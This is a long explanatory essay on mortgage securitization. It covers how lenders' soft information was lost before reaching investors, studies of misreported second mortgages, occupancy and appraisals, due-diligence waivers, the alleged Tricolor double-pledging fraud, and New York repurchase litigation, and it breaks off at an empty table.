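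## Studies of what distant investors could not see

Investors had little information for checking whether a lender had been careful. The lender's file on a borrower might hold an appraisal, bank statements and a loan officer's notes from a phone call. Only a spreadsheet row went down the chain, listing the credit score, loan size, ratio of the loan to the house's value, interest rate, loan type, zip code and a label for how much paperwork the borrower had supplied. Rating agencies used thousands of these rows to grade the securities. Several studies examine what information was lost along the chain, and whether lenders stopped gathering facts that the spreadsheet had no column for.

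### Two borrowers with the same row

Suppose two people each apply for a loan of 100, with the same credit score of 640 and the same down payment. One has a permanent job at a hospital and a 4% chance of defaulting. The other works at a factory that is about to lay people off and has a 16% chance. If each default costs 40, the expected losses are 1.6 and 6.4. A spreadsheet that records only the loan amount, credit score and down payment has identical rows for both applicants. If such applicants are evenly split between the two situations, the best prediction anyone can make from the row is a 10% chance of default for each.

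A phone call to the employer would help distinguish borrowers with secure jobs from those with insecure ones. Suppose the loan officer calls, writes "secure" or "insecure" in the file, and is right 80% of the time. Applicants marked secure then default 6.4% of the time and those marked insecure 13.6%. If a clerk summarizes the note for the buyer and reports the officer's label correctly 80% of the time, the default rates for the buyer's two labels are 7.8% and 12.2%. The buyer then sees a gap of about four percentage points, although the actual gap between the two groups of borrowers is 12. If the clerk leaves the note out, the buyer sees no gap.

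A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, says that this loss can't be undone further down the chain. Let X be whether the borrower will default, Y the lender's file, and Z the row that someone makes from the file without looking at anything else. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No rating model, however sophisticated, can learn more about this borrower from the row than the file contained. A buyer can get around the limit only with fresh evidence, such as the new credit reports that some buyers of the large mortgage bank's loans ordered. An AI agent several links down a chain faces the same limit unless it redoes the work or receives a full log of it.

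The theorem leaves open why the fact is missing. The lender may never have called the factory, it may have called but not passed on the answer, or the rating agency may have received the answer and given it no weight. (A lender could also send something false, which is a separate problem.) The remedy depends on the cause. Adding a column to the spreadsheet helps if the lender has the answer but hasn't passed it on. It doesn't help if the agency ignores the column, and it gets the lender to make the call only if someone can verify what the lender enters.

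### Why lenders stop calling

*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) considers this problem inside a single company. A manager who can't convince superiors of what he has learned gets little benefit from learning it, so he stops trying to learn it. Large companies with many layers therefore do better than small ones when employees can "harden" information into something they can pass upward, and worse when employees can't. Stein applied the idea to bank mergers. Lending to small businesses, which relies heavily on soft information, falls sharply when large banks buy small ones.

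*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) extended the argument to lenders that sell their loans. In their model, a lender sees a borrower's hard information for free and can pay to learn soft information. Investors can't verify the soft information, so the price they pay for a loan depends only on its row and interest rate. A lender that learns of the factory layoffs therefore earns more by making the loan and selling it than by turning the borrower away. Investors expect this and price every loan as average for its row, so the lender has no reason to call the factory.

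Lenders have more reason to collect soft information about a loan if they might have to keep it. Rajan and colleagues proved that lenders will collect soft information, where it is worth having, only if the share of loans they sell is below some threshold. Above a second threshold, there is an equilibrium in which lenders rely on hard information alone. As in most models of loan sales, investors aren't fooled, but anyone who prices loans with a formula based on past data will be.

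### Default models that stopped working

The two applicants with scores of 640 show how such a formula goes wrong. While lenders call employers and reject the factory worker, 4% of borrowers with this spreadsheet row default, so a model fitted to their records will predict 4%. Once lenders stop calling, 10% of borrowers with the same row default, and the model's prediction is six percentage points too low. This is an example of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical relationship can break down when the people behind the data change their behavior.

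Rajan and colleagues looked for this failure in about 2.9 million securitized subprime loans made from 1997 to 2006. They first tested whether lenders had come to rely more on hard information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in the interest rates that borrowers paid in 1997, 14% in 2000 and 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 7% a year for scores below 600, where soft information should matter most, and by about 2.5% a year for higher scores.

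They then fitted a model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans on average. They used it to predict defaults within two years on loans made from 2001 to 2006, when the average was about 70%. The model's predictions were too low every year, and the error grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, but the model had predicted about 6%. House prices across the country were higher two years after those loans were made, so a national fall in prices can't explain the gap.

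Falling prices did matter for later loans. The table shows by how many percentage points actual defaults exceeded predictions when Rajan and colleagues added more information to the model.

| Model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Fitted to all loans from 1997 to the year before | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| The same, with the next two years' house prices added | 4.9 | 6.1 |

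The last row uses house prices that no forecaster could have had, so this is a demanding test. Even so, the remaining errors only roughly measure the effect of lost soft information. They may overstate it, because the prices are state averages and some neighborhoods did much worse. They may also understate it, because a model fitted to loans from 2001 onward already reflects some of the decline in screening.

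The pattern of the errors is more persuasive than their size. They were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, and from 2003 on they were larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones, even though both types were concentrated in largely the same zip codes. When Rajan and colleagues used the same method to predict defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, the average error was close to zero. Cheaper funding alone doesn't explain why interest rates converged, because lenders that accepted riskier borrowers and knew who they were would have charged them more, and rates would have spread out.

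In the published article, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) put more weight on what lenders reported. They found that lenders came to base interest rates only on the variables they passed to investors, ignoring other information relevant to credit. The interest rate became a worse predictor of default. This evidence can't distinguish a lender that never called the factory from one that called and lent anyway, because both would charge the factory worker the same rate as the hospital worker.

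Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization is the main reason default-prediction models fail. They studied loans made across the market between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders had kept, and used models fitted to each year's loans to predict defaults on every other year's. The predictions were often very inaccurate, even for loans made after 2008, when private securitization had practically disappeared. A random forest, a machine-learning method that can pick up much more complicated patterns, also failed.

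Kiefer and Mayock's explanation is that the same credit score and down payment indicate different risks at different times. A borrower with a score of 640 is more likely to lose a job in some years than in others, and they used a long-running household survey to show that such links shift. Fitting the models to a mix of good and bad years generally made the standard model more stable but did little for the random forest.

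Lenders still sold most of their loans after 2008, largely through Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and federal programs, so Kiefer and Mayock haven't shown that models fail when lenders expect to keep the loans they make. But they have shown that a failed model by itself is weak evidence of careless lending. The case that soft information was lost depends on the narrowing of interest rates and on where the errors were largest.

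### Distance inside one bank

Studies of a single bank can examine the information more directly, because the bank's records show what its staff wrote down. Liberti and Mian (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, used the credit dossiers of large companies that had applied for loans. The dossiers show both what the loan officer collected and how the person who made the final decision used it. When more layers of management or more miles separated the two, the decision depended less on the officer's subjective judgments and more on objective facts. The officer had gathered the soft information and sent it up, but the bank gave it less weight because of this separation.

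Ignoring a loan officer's good opinion of a borrower isn't always a mistake. The opinion may reflect a bribe or a friendship, and a rule based on hard facts is harder to bend. In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig studied a reorganization of roughly 2,000 bank branches in India. Branches that gained layers of management lent less freely, used more standardized contracts and made loans that performed worse. But the more hierarchical branches did better in places with a lot of corruption. A mortgage buyer was probably right to ignore brokers' praise for their own customers.

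### Loan officers paid by volume

The clearest evidence on incentives comes from a bank that sold none of the loans studied. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines a pilot program in the small-business unit of one of the largest US commercial banks. In 2005 the bank cut the fixed salaries of about half its loan officers in New England by 20% and offered them bonuses. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollars they lent, and a quarter each on the number of loans and how fast they made decisions. The other officers stayed on fixed salaries.

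The bank chose the officers based on which of two old personnel systems held their records, not on their past performance. In 2004 the two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans. Agarwal and Ben-David could therefore compare how each group changed, using more than 30,000 applications handled by more than 130 officers.

The bank wanted the officers to find new customers, but neither the number nor the quality of applications rose significantly. The officers on bonuses approved more of the applications they already had. They made about 31% more loans, and the average loan was about 15% larger. They approved more money than the applicant had asked for in 17% of cases, compared with 3.5% for the other group.

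On paper, the borrowers they approved looked no riskier than the other group's. But 5.2% of their loans fell at least 90 days behind within a year, compared with 4.2% of the other group's. External credit scores counted for almost twice as much in their decisions. The officer's own risk rating of the applicant counted for about two-thirds less, and its remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

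Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers overlooked unfavorable soft information, but they may never have gathered some of it. The officers' ratings no longer predicted default among loans made by those on bonuses, though they still did in the other group. An officer who had formed a sound opinion and then ignored it would have left a useful rating in the file. The ratings may have become worthless because hurried officers had stopped investigating, or because they wrote down whatever would get the loan approved.

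A default model fitted to the bank's 2004 loans stopped working for the bonus group, much as Rajan and colleagues' model had for subprime mortgages. It failed mainly on loans that were larger than the applicant had requested or unusually large for that kind of borrower, and still predicted defaults reasonably well for ordinary amounts. So part of the failure came from applying the model to loans unlike any it had been fitted to, which can happen even if nobody loses soft information.

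The bank had tried to guard against carelessness by excluding officers from the bonus plan if reviewers later found fault with more than 5% of their approvals. Defaults rose anyway, and at the beginning of 2006 the bank's risk managers recommended ending the program, which the bank did. It caught the problem in about a year because it bore the losses itself and reviewed the results every month. If it had been selling the loans, its accounts would have shown the higher volume but not the defaults, which would have fallen on the buyers.

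The pilot also shows that a lender can keep all of its loans and still employ people who gain by not checking them. *Loan Prospecting* (Heider and Inderst, 2012) offers a theory of why a bank might accept this. When competition makes it more important to find new customers, the bank has to reward officers for bringing in loans, and it becomes harder to get them to report their doubts. The bank may then lower its standards and rely only on hard information.

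### Ratings as certificates

A rating is in effect a certificate, paid for by the sponsor, that sums up thousands of rows of loan data in a few letters. It can't restore information the lender left out, but the rating agency can allow for the gap. If many loans in a pool are labeled "low documentation", for example, the agency can demand a larger cushion below the triple-A slice.

Rajan and colleagues tested whether rating agencies had allowed for the decline in screening. An agency that had noticed the decline should have demanded larger triple-A cushions for the pools whose losses an old model would most underestimate. The researchers took pools of loans made in 2005 and 2006 in which at least 30% of the loans had low documentation, and compared the size of each pool's cushion with the amount by which their default model underestimated its default losses. They found practically no relationship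 between the two.

This is fairly good evidence that the ratings did not reflect differences in risk among these pools, but it doesn't show that the agencies could have foreseen all of those differences. Some pools did worse than the model predicted because house prices fell further in some places than in others, which an honest agency might not have foreseen. Rajan and colleagues say the agencies either were unaware of the change in loan quality or chose to overlook it, but their comparison doesn't show which.

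It also does not show that the agencies went wrong because sellers paid them. An agency paid by investors would have made the same error if it had used and trusted the same model. In November 2007, after the market had collapsed, Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60%. It needed no new facts about the borrowers to do this, because the data lenders sent already included each loan's documentation label.

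## Audits of what sellers reported about their loans

Standard & Poor's could improve its model without new data only if the data it already had were accurate, and many entries were false. Before 2008, the data that investors received often omitted a borrower's second mortgage or listed an investment property as the borrower's home. Economists later found these errors by comparing the data with credit files, property records and independent valuations. Buyers can pay less for loans when they see that information is missing, but they can't adjust the price for a false entry they have no reason to doubt.

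### Second mortgages missing from the data

Suppose someone buys a $200,000 house with a first mortgage of $160,000 and a second of $40,000. In a foreclosure, the second lender collects only after the first. If investors in the first mortgage don't know about the second, they see a loan for 80% of the house's value and assume the owner has $40,000 to lose. If prices then fell 10%, they would think the owner still had $20,000 to lose, but the owner would owe $20,000 more than the house was worth.

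Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, looked for unreported second mortgages among securitized loans without a government guarantee, a $2 trillion market in 2007. They matched the data given to investors with borrowers' files at the credit bureau Equifax. Of the loans reported as having no second mortgage, just over 7% had one on a strict definition and 13.6% on a broader one. The reported ratio of debt to house value on the misreported loans was about 20 percentage points too low on average. Every reputable firm in the market had sold securities containing such loans.

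Loans with a hidden second mortgage were about 10 percentage points more likely to default than similar loans without one, an increase of about 70%. Lenders charged these borrowers slightly higher interest rates, but the markup was much smaller than on loans whose second mortgages they disclosed. Investors did not pay less for pools that contained the misreported loans.

Piskorski and colleagues also compared one large subprime lender's internal records with what investors saw. In almost every case, the lender knew about the second mortgage. For a broader group of lenders, public registries of deeds listed almost all the second mortgages missing from investors' data, and the bank that made the first loan had also made virtually all of these. Borrowers had therefore not hidden these debts from their lenders, and the information was lost somewhere between the lenders' records and the data investors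 received.

### Occupancy and appraisals

In *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) counted three signs of misreporting: an unreported second mortgage, a false statement that the borrower would live in the house, and an inflated appraisal. About 48% of the loans had at least one, and those loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent. They were surprised that misreporting was about as common among fully documented loans as among low-documentation ones. The same lender had made both loans in two-thirds of the cases with an unreported second mortgage. That is a smaller share than Piskorski and colleagues found, so borrowers could have concealed the debt from the lender in more of the cases.

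The other two kinds of false statement could easily have entered earlier in the chain. A borrower has a reason to claim that they live in the house, because lenders usually charge landlords more. UT News' *Lending fraud could wreck economy again* (2020), summarizing a review by Griffin, notes that appraisers depended on lenders for business, so they had a reason to supply whatever value a loan required. *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (Strauss, 2016), a digest of Griffin and Maturana's paper, lists homebuyers, appraisers, lenders and underwriters (the banks that sold the securities) as contributors to the misreporting.

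Kruger and Maturana (2021) compared appraisals with estimates from automated valuation models, which predict a house's value statistically, in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*. For home purchase loans, 45% of appraisals exactly equaled the purchase price, and practically none were below it. Appraisals were higher than the automated estimate 60% of the time, and 5% higher on average.

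Some of this may be innocent, because an appraiser who knows the agreed price can reasonably treat it as evidence of the house's value, and a low appraisal may stop a loan from being made, which keeps it out of the data. But high appraisals also predicted delinquency and losses on the securities. Lenders charged higher interest rates on loans with high appraisals, while the prices of the securities hardly reflected those appraisals. Lenders seem to have priced in some of the risk that investors did not, as with second mortgages.

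### Error, carelessness or deceit

A mismatch between two databases doesn't prove that anyone lied, because the researchers might have matched a loan to the wrong person's credit file and found a second mortgage that the borrower didn't have. But such an error wouldn't make the borrower more likely to default, so the 70% difference suggests that most of the matches were right. The deeds are even better evidence, because they record the second mortgages independently of the credit bureau.

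Clerical error is harder to rule out. If a lender left the second-mortgage field blank and another firm's software read the blank as "none", real debts would disappear from the data without anyone intending it, even if the lender knew about them. Every error made the loan look safer because the researchers counted only missing mortgages, so that pattern doesn't rule out clerical error.

*Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, a preliminary draft by Yavas and Zhu, gives some support to the innocent explanation. They studied both loans that banks had kept and loans that private firms had securitized, and found that more than 40% of second mortgages went unreported. A bank that keeps a loan has no investor to deceive about it, so some of the omissions were probably due to poor records or borrowers who concealed debts. The result also suggests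 that a lender's stake in a loan doesn't guarantee accurate data about it.

The best evidence of deceit comes from outside the databases. According to UT News, many underwriters admitted in settlements with the US Justice Department that they had knowingly put false figures into prospectuses. Banks negotiate the wording of settlements, and these admissions don't establish what share of the false entries was deliberate, but they make it implausible that all of them were clerical errors. Intent matters less to a buyer who wants compensation under a warranty, because a false statement can breach the warranty even if nobody lied. Similarly, a relay that promised one AI model and supplied another could breach a warranty without intending to deceive.

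Carelessness is a third possible explanation for the misreporting. In a blog post on Griffin and Maturana's work, the Atlanta Fed (2013) suggested treating misreporting as a measure of how diligently lenders had checked. This fits occupancy, which a lender has to investigate, better than it fits second mortgages, since a lender doesn't need to investigate a loan it made itself.

### How much the false statements mattered

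Economists at the Atlanta Fed doubt that misreporting did much to cause the crisis. *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) argues that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions, and a later post adds that it had little or no effect on their forecasts of defaults.

The finding that misreported pools sold at no discount is compatible with investors having assumed that a tenth of the "no second mortgage" entries were false and paid a little less for every pool. They would then have been right about the average pool, but would have overpaid for the least accurate pools and underpaid for the most accurate. A seller would have gained nothing by reporting honestly.

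Hidden second mortgages alone can't explain the scale of the defaults. If 7% of loans were 10 percentage points more likely to default because of them, the overall default rate would rise by only 0.7 points, or about 1.4 points on the broader definition. Griffin and Maturana's three signs together could explain much more. If 48% of loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent, the extra delinquencies would make up about a fifth of all delinquencies.

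Accurate reporting wouldn't have prevented all of that fifth, because a borrower who put no money down is just as likely to default when investors know about it. But investors who knew would have paid less for the loan, and the lender might then have refused to make it. Griffin thinks the effects of fraud went further, and found signs that it had inflated the housing bubble and made the crash steeper.

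### Loans that failed review

Sponsors had a chance to catch many of these problems before they bought the loans. They hired due-diligence firms to compare a sample of loan files with the lender's guidelines, the law and the electronic data. *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010) describes this process at Clayton Holdings, a leading firm where Beal was a senior vice president. The client chose the sample, generally 10% to 20% of the pool, and paid a standard fee for each loan whether or not it passed. Clayton did not check whether the documents were authentic, so a loan with a forged pay slip could pass.

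According to HuffPost, Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans between January 2006 and June 2007. It failed 28% of them because they broke the guidelines and had no strengths to compensate. Clients waived the objection for 39% of the failed loans, or 11% of all loans reviewed. The table shows some of the results by client, from *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report.

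| Client | Loans that failed review | Share of failed loans waived | Waived loans as a share of all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 20% | 33% | 6% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% | 7% |
| JP Morgan | 27% | 51% | 14% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% | 17% |
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% | 13% |
| All clients | 28% | 39% | 11% |

These figures don't show which banks were more honest. A loan could break the guidelines because the file had no appraisal, or because the borrower's credit score was 640 when the lender required 650. Some clients also added stricter rules, which produced more failures and more waivers. Beal testified that Deutsche Bank was one of the tougher clients. Moody's told the commission that a pool with many waivers from very tight standards could be safer than one with no waivers from very loose standards. Clayton also generally didn't know which loans a client finally bought.

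The small samples probably let through more bad loans than the waivers did. Suppose a sponsor has 100 loans from a pool of 1,000 reviewed at random, with Clayton's average results. Of these, 28 fail, and the sponsor accepts 11 and rejects 17. Among the 900 loans that nobody reviewed, about 252 would also have failed. The review has cut the share of failing loans only from 28% to about 27%. Rejecting all 28 would have cut it to 26%. (If the sponsor had deliberately picked the riskiest-looking loans, the other 900 would be better than this.)

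A high failure rate in the sample should have led the sponsor to review more of the pool. But near the end of the boom, samples sometimes shrank to 5% of the pool, according to HuffPost. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, told the commission that lenders had more bargaining power, because a sponsor that rejected many loans might lose the lender's business to a competitor.

New Century also put some rejected loans into new pools, and another lender, Fremont, stopped trying to sell a loan only after three rejections. If each buyer reviews a random 10% of the pool, the chance that a bad loan is sampled all three times is one in 1,000.

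Sponsors used Clayton's reports to negotiate lower prices from lenders. The sponsors could have passed the findings on to investors, but Beal knew of no prospectus that mentioned Clayton's work, and Johnson recalled only one European deal that disclosed them. Johnson also offered the data to the three main rating agencies in 2006 and 2007. He said they liked it but declined, because a stricter agency would have lost business to its rivals.

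Buyers who had to bear the losses didn't always act on a bad review. Freddie Mac, which normally bore the default risk on mortgages it bought, waived 60% of its loans that failed review, according to HuffPost. At Citigroup, Richard Bowen supervised the review of subprime loans that the bank intended to keep. He told the commission that the chief risk officer for consumer lending had changed large numbers of decisions from "turn down" to "approved". Without the reasons for the waivers and changed decisions, we can't tell how many were mistakes, but they cast doubt on the idea that a retained stake guarantees careful buying.

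### Tricolor and the same loan pledged twice

Tricolor, a Texas company that sold used cars and lent to subprime buyers, filed for bankruptcy on September 10, 2025. In August 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued three former executives. It alleges that Tricolor raised more than $1.9 billion from bonds backed by car loans while promising some loans to more than one bond deal or lender (Romero, 2026, *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole*).

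The complaint also alleges that the pools contained loans that borrowers had stopped paying and loans that the company had invented using fake vehicle identification numbers. The executives allegedly altered the monthly reports that creditors relied on. The SEC says about $800 million of collateral was missing. A forensic firm hired by the bankruptcy trustee put the overstatement at $675 million or more. Investors were owed about $945 million, according to *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud* (Pape, 2026).

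If the allegations are right, this was a cruder fraud than most of the misreporting before 2008. A mortgage with a hidden second loan was riskier than it looked, but the investor still owned it. When a lender pledges one $10,000 car loan to two creditors for $9,000 each, both can confirm that the car is real and that the borrower is paying, but to discover the double pledge they would have to compare their lists of loans or consult a shared register.

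Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges. Tricolor's former chief operating officer had pleaded guilty by late June 2026 (Law360, *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*). By mid-August, a federal judge had refused to dismiss a criminal-enterprise charge against the founder and former chief executive (Law360, *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*). In late September, the founder asked the judge to exclude evidence from searches of his communications (Law360, *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case*). No court has ruled on the SEC's allegations.

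It is unclear whether a retained stake influenced Tricolor's conduct. US rules by then generally required sponsors to keep at least 5% of the risk of such bonds, but Romero's account of the complaint doesn't include how much Tricolor kept. If Tricolor did comply, the stake failed to prevent the alleged fraud, perhaps because it was small compared with the gain from pledging a loan twice. In the example, the second pledge brings in $9,000 at once, while 5% of the loan is worth $500. The stake would also have belonged to the company, whereas the SEC says the chief executive personally received a $15 million bonus during the scheme.

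## Repurchase claims against lenders after the crash

Mortgage sellers often gave warranties about their loans and had to buy back any loan that breached them, which gave investors a remedy for false data. *Representations & Warranties, Fraud, and Risk Shifting* (Schwarcz, 2022) describes warranties as a way to narrow the information gap between buyer and seller and to shift risk between them. Buyers also hoped that the threat of a repurchase claim, or putback, would make lenders check borrowers properly. After the crash, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collected tens of billions of dollars through these claims. Investors in private trusts had a harder time, partly because many lenders had failed and partly because New York's courts strictly enforced deadlines and procedures.

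### How a breach was supposed to reach the lender

The lender made promises about each loan it sold to the sponsor, and the sponsor made its own promises when it resold the loan. The sponsor usually sold to a shell company, which passed the loan to the trust along with the right to enforce the sponsor's promises. If a loan did not match those promises, the trust could demand that the sponsor buy it back, and the sponsor could make a similar demand of the lender. Each firm would recover from the one that had sold it the loan, until the loss reached the original lender.

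A typical sale agreement contained more than 50 promises, according to McCoy and Wachter's *Representations and Warranties*. Most disputes concerned a few of them, including promises that the loan's data were accurate, that the borrower would make the first three payments on time, and that nobody had committed fraud. The seller was liable even for a false statement it couldn't have known was false, if the error materially harmed the loan's value or the buyer's interests. But it had not guaranteed that the borrower would keep paying. Investors bore the loss if a borrower defaulted after losing a truthfully reported job, while the trust could ask the seller to buy back the loan if the job had never existed.

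A buyer could return a loan that breached a warranty before losing any money on it, but McCoy and Wachter note that buyers generally ignored small errors until a loan defaulted. While house prices were rising, troubled borrowers could refinance, so buyers had little reason to check the loan files. The threat of a putback was therefore weakest during the boom, when lending standards were falling. Investors trusted the warranties anyway, and the rating agencies encouraged that trust by advertising that they reviewed the warranties in every private deal.

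### Nineteen years from sale to settlement

Suppose a borrower says he will live in a house but rents it out, and his loan goes into a real trust, Home Equity Asset Trust 2007-1. The trust's sponsor, DLJ Mortgage Capital, filled it with 5,149 loans and completed the deal in February 2007. Chief Judge DiFiore described what happened next in *U.S. Bank National Association v. DLJ Mortgage Capital, Inc.*, a 2022 ruling by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court.

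In November 2011 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which was running Freddie Mac as its conservator, listed 304 loans that it said breached DLJ's promises. It sent the list to the trustee, U.S. Bank, because the contract gave the trustee the right to enforce those promises. In December the trustee forwarded the list to DLJ, which had 90 days to correct each defect or buy the loan back for its unpaid principal plus accrued interest. The trustee listed another 900 loans in March 2012. DLJ agreed to buy back about 40 of the 1,204, and the trustee sued in February 2013.

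For each loan, the trustee had to prove that a breach had occurred, that it had materially increased the risk of loss, and that DLJ had received notice of it or discovered it independently. The trustee's expert repeated the lender's work loan by loan, comparing the files with wage statistics, bankruptcy records and tax filings. For the rented house, he might have found a tax return listing a different address for the borrower. DLJ's expert answered that lenders could make exceptions to their guidelines and that documents could be missing for innocent reasons.

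The trustee's expert reviewed 1,059 loans and concluded that 783 were in breach, but the trustee's letters had listed only 303 of those. The trustee argued that the remaining 480 were covered because it had also demanded that DLJ buy back every other loan in breach. The Court of Appeals disagreed. DiFiore reasoned that DLJ could hardly inspect a file and make a decision within 90 days without knowing which loan the trustee meant.

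The trustee also tried to prove that DLJ had discovered the problems with those 480 loans itself. It had evidence that DLJ's staff had worried about particular lenders and that the firm's quality controls had flaws. Cohen (2024), the trial judge in *U.S. Bank N.A. v DLJ Mtge. Capital, Inc*, wanted evidence about individual loans or identifiable groups of them, and found enough for only 34. The claims on the other 446 failed, however bad the loans were. He held DLJ liable for 210 of the 783 loans (27%).

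The trustee won a judgment of $66.6 million, according to its law firm, Kasowitz, and a settlement for $66.39 million became final in February 2026. Only a few cases about mortgage securities went to trial after the crisis.

In the earlier example, a lender had to bear about 42% of the losses before checking was worth the cost. If the trustee's expert was right about all 783 loans, DLJ had to pay for only 27% of them, so a seller that foresaw this result would have had too little reason to check. But the expert was probably wrong about some of them, since the judge rejected the claims on about two in five of the loans that had met the notice requirement.

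### Who had to act and who paid

Investors in a private trust usually couldn't sue a seller directly. Holders of at least 25% of the votes first had to ask the trustee to act, and they often had to find the evidence too. In *ACE Securities Corp. v DB Structured Products, Inc* (New York Court of Appeals, 2015), two investment funds with 25% of the votes hired a firm to examine some of the trust's loan files. They alleged that 99% of the examined loans breached at least one warranty.

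Few investors would find such a review worthwhile on their own. Suppose two funds spend $1 million on it and will receive a quarter of whatever the trust recovers. The trust must recover more than $4 million for them to break even, although a recovery of $2 million would leave the investors as a group better off. (The funds' real share would depend on which tranches they owned.)

A trustee could have acted for all the investors, but some contracts did not require it to. In *IKB International, S.A. v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2023), Garcia, writing for the Court of Appeals, considered claims by German banks that trustees had failed to enforce repurchase obligations. Of the 86 trusts in the wider litigation, 61 had contracts saying that the trustee, or someone acting for it, "shall enforce" the obligations. The other 25 contracts did not say who should, and the court ruled that trustees under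 those contracts had a right to enforce the obligations but no duty to do so, at least until an "event of default" as defined in the contract.

Investors were still suing trustees in 2025. In New York Supreme Court's *Park Royal I LLC et al vs. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2025), they accused Wells Fargo of neglecting repurchase claims. In October 2025, a New York Supreme Court (2025) judge was still handling IKB's 2015 suit against U.S. Bank. But it is mostly too late to file new suits. In another case, the New York Supreme Court (2025), a trial court, had found that investors must sue a trustee within 12 years of the trust's closing unless something pauses the deadline. For trusts created in 2006 and 2007, that period ended by 2019.

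### Late claims and limited remedies

The funds in the ACE case lost because they acted too late. The sponsor, DB Structured Products, had sold 8,815 loans in March 2006 and made more than 50 promises about their condition on the closing date. Defaults later cost the trust and its investors almost $330 million, on securities worth $500 million when issued. The funds sued on March 28, 2012, exactly six years after the closing, and the trustee took over the case that September.

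New York allows six years for a contract claim. The trustee argued that the sponsor broke the contract again each time it refused to buy back a bad loan, so the six years began with the refusal. A trial judge agreed, reasoning that the deal was structured to put the risk of noncompliant loans on the sponsor. But the New York Court of Appeals ruled that the sponsor's promises described the loans on the closing date, so any false promise was broken that day and the six years began then. The duty to repurchase was only the remedy. The judges contrasted this with an older case in which a roofing company had guaranteed repairs for 20 years. Because that company had promised a future service, each failure to repair the roof gave the customer a new claim.

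Suing on the last possible day didn't help the funds either, because the contract gave the sponsor 90 days after notice to buy back a loan before anyone could sue. The sponsor needed to receive notice by late December 2011, but the funds first wrote to the trustee on January 12, 2012. So investors had less than six years to notice the defaults, assemble 25% of the votes, review the files and get the trustee to notify the sponsor. The parties could agree to suspend the time limit, as JPMorgan Chase and the trustees of several trusts did in November 2013 during settlement talks.

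The rule gives sellers certainty, and the court pointed out that a loan might default after 10 or 20 years for reasons unrelated to any false statement. But the six-year period starts at the same time for both sides, even though the seller knows what it checked on the day of the sale and investors may learn of a problem only after several years of defaults.

Many contracts made repurchase the only remedy for a breach. The insurer Ambac guaranteed payments on 17 deals, backed by more than 300,000 loans, that the lender Countrywide sponsored between 2004 and 2006. When defaults rose, Ambac reviewed about 8,800 loan files and alleged material breaches in about 7,900 of them. It sought $2.2 billion in damages, according to the law firm Orrick in *New York Court of Appeals Requires Ambac to Follow Repurchase Protocol*.

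Ambac argued that the limit on remedies applied to individual bad loans, whereas Countrywide had misrepresented its operations as a whole. In *Ambac Assur. Corp. v Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (Garcia, 2018), the Court of Appeals ruled that the broader accusation rested on the same bad loans and so had the same remedy. A seller with defects in nine loans out of ten therefore faced the same loan-by-loan process as a seller with a few mistakes. Ambac could still pursue a fraud claim, but it had to show that it had justifiably relied on false statements and that they had caused its losses. It also had to pay its own legal fees, even if it won.

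Trustees have tried to get around these limits by suing lenders for failing to report breaches they knew about. In *US Bank NA v EquiFirst Corp* (2025), New York's Appellate Division dismissed one such claim because the lender, EquiFirst, already had a repurchase obligation.

### Sellers that could no longer pay

More than 100 nonbank lenders collapsed after losing their funding in 2007, according to McCoy and Wachter. Suppose such a lender has sold $1 billion of loans and has $10 million of capital. If it loses 40% on each loan it buys back, repurchases of $25 million will use up its capital. That is only 2.5% of the loans it sold, and buyers with later claims will recover little.

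New Century failed partly because loan buyers demanded repurchases under the warranties it had given to protect them, and its failure left some of those buyers unpaid. The threat of more claims also does little to restrain such a lender, since it can't lose more than its capital however many bad loans it sells.

A repurchase promise from a large bank acting as sponsor was safer, and the biggest banks survived years of claims. But when the original lender had failed, the sponsor had nobody to recover from. The sponsor, which had bought the bad loan, perhaps after its own careless review, then bore the loss instead of the firm that had made the loan.

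### Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collected more

Between January 2009 and September 2015, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collected $76.1 billion from more than 3,000 companies on loans they had bought. They dropped another $61.9 billion of demands, so they collected about 55% of the total. On the claims they settled, they received much less per loan, on average, than they had paid. Their claims seem to have covered only a small share of the loans they bought. Among fully documented 30-year fixed-rate loans in selected deals, claims covered less than 2% of the original balances.

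They also recovered money by suing over private mortgage securities they had bought as investors. Those suits alleged violations of securities law and sometimes fraud, so the limits on repurchase claims didn't apply. There is no reliable total for what private trusts recovered through repurchase claims, but the table compares some individual results with the amounts at stake.

| Claimant | What was at stake | Result |
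|---|---|---|
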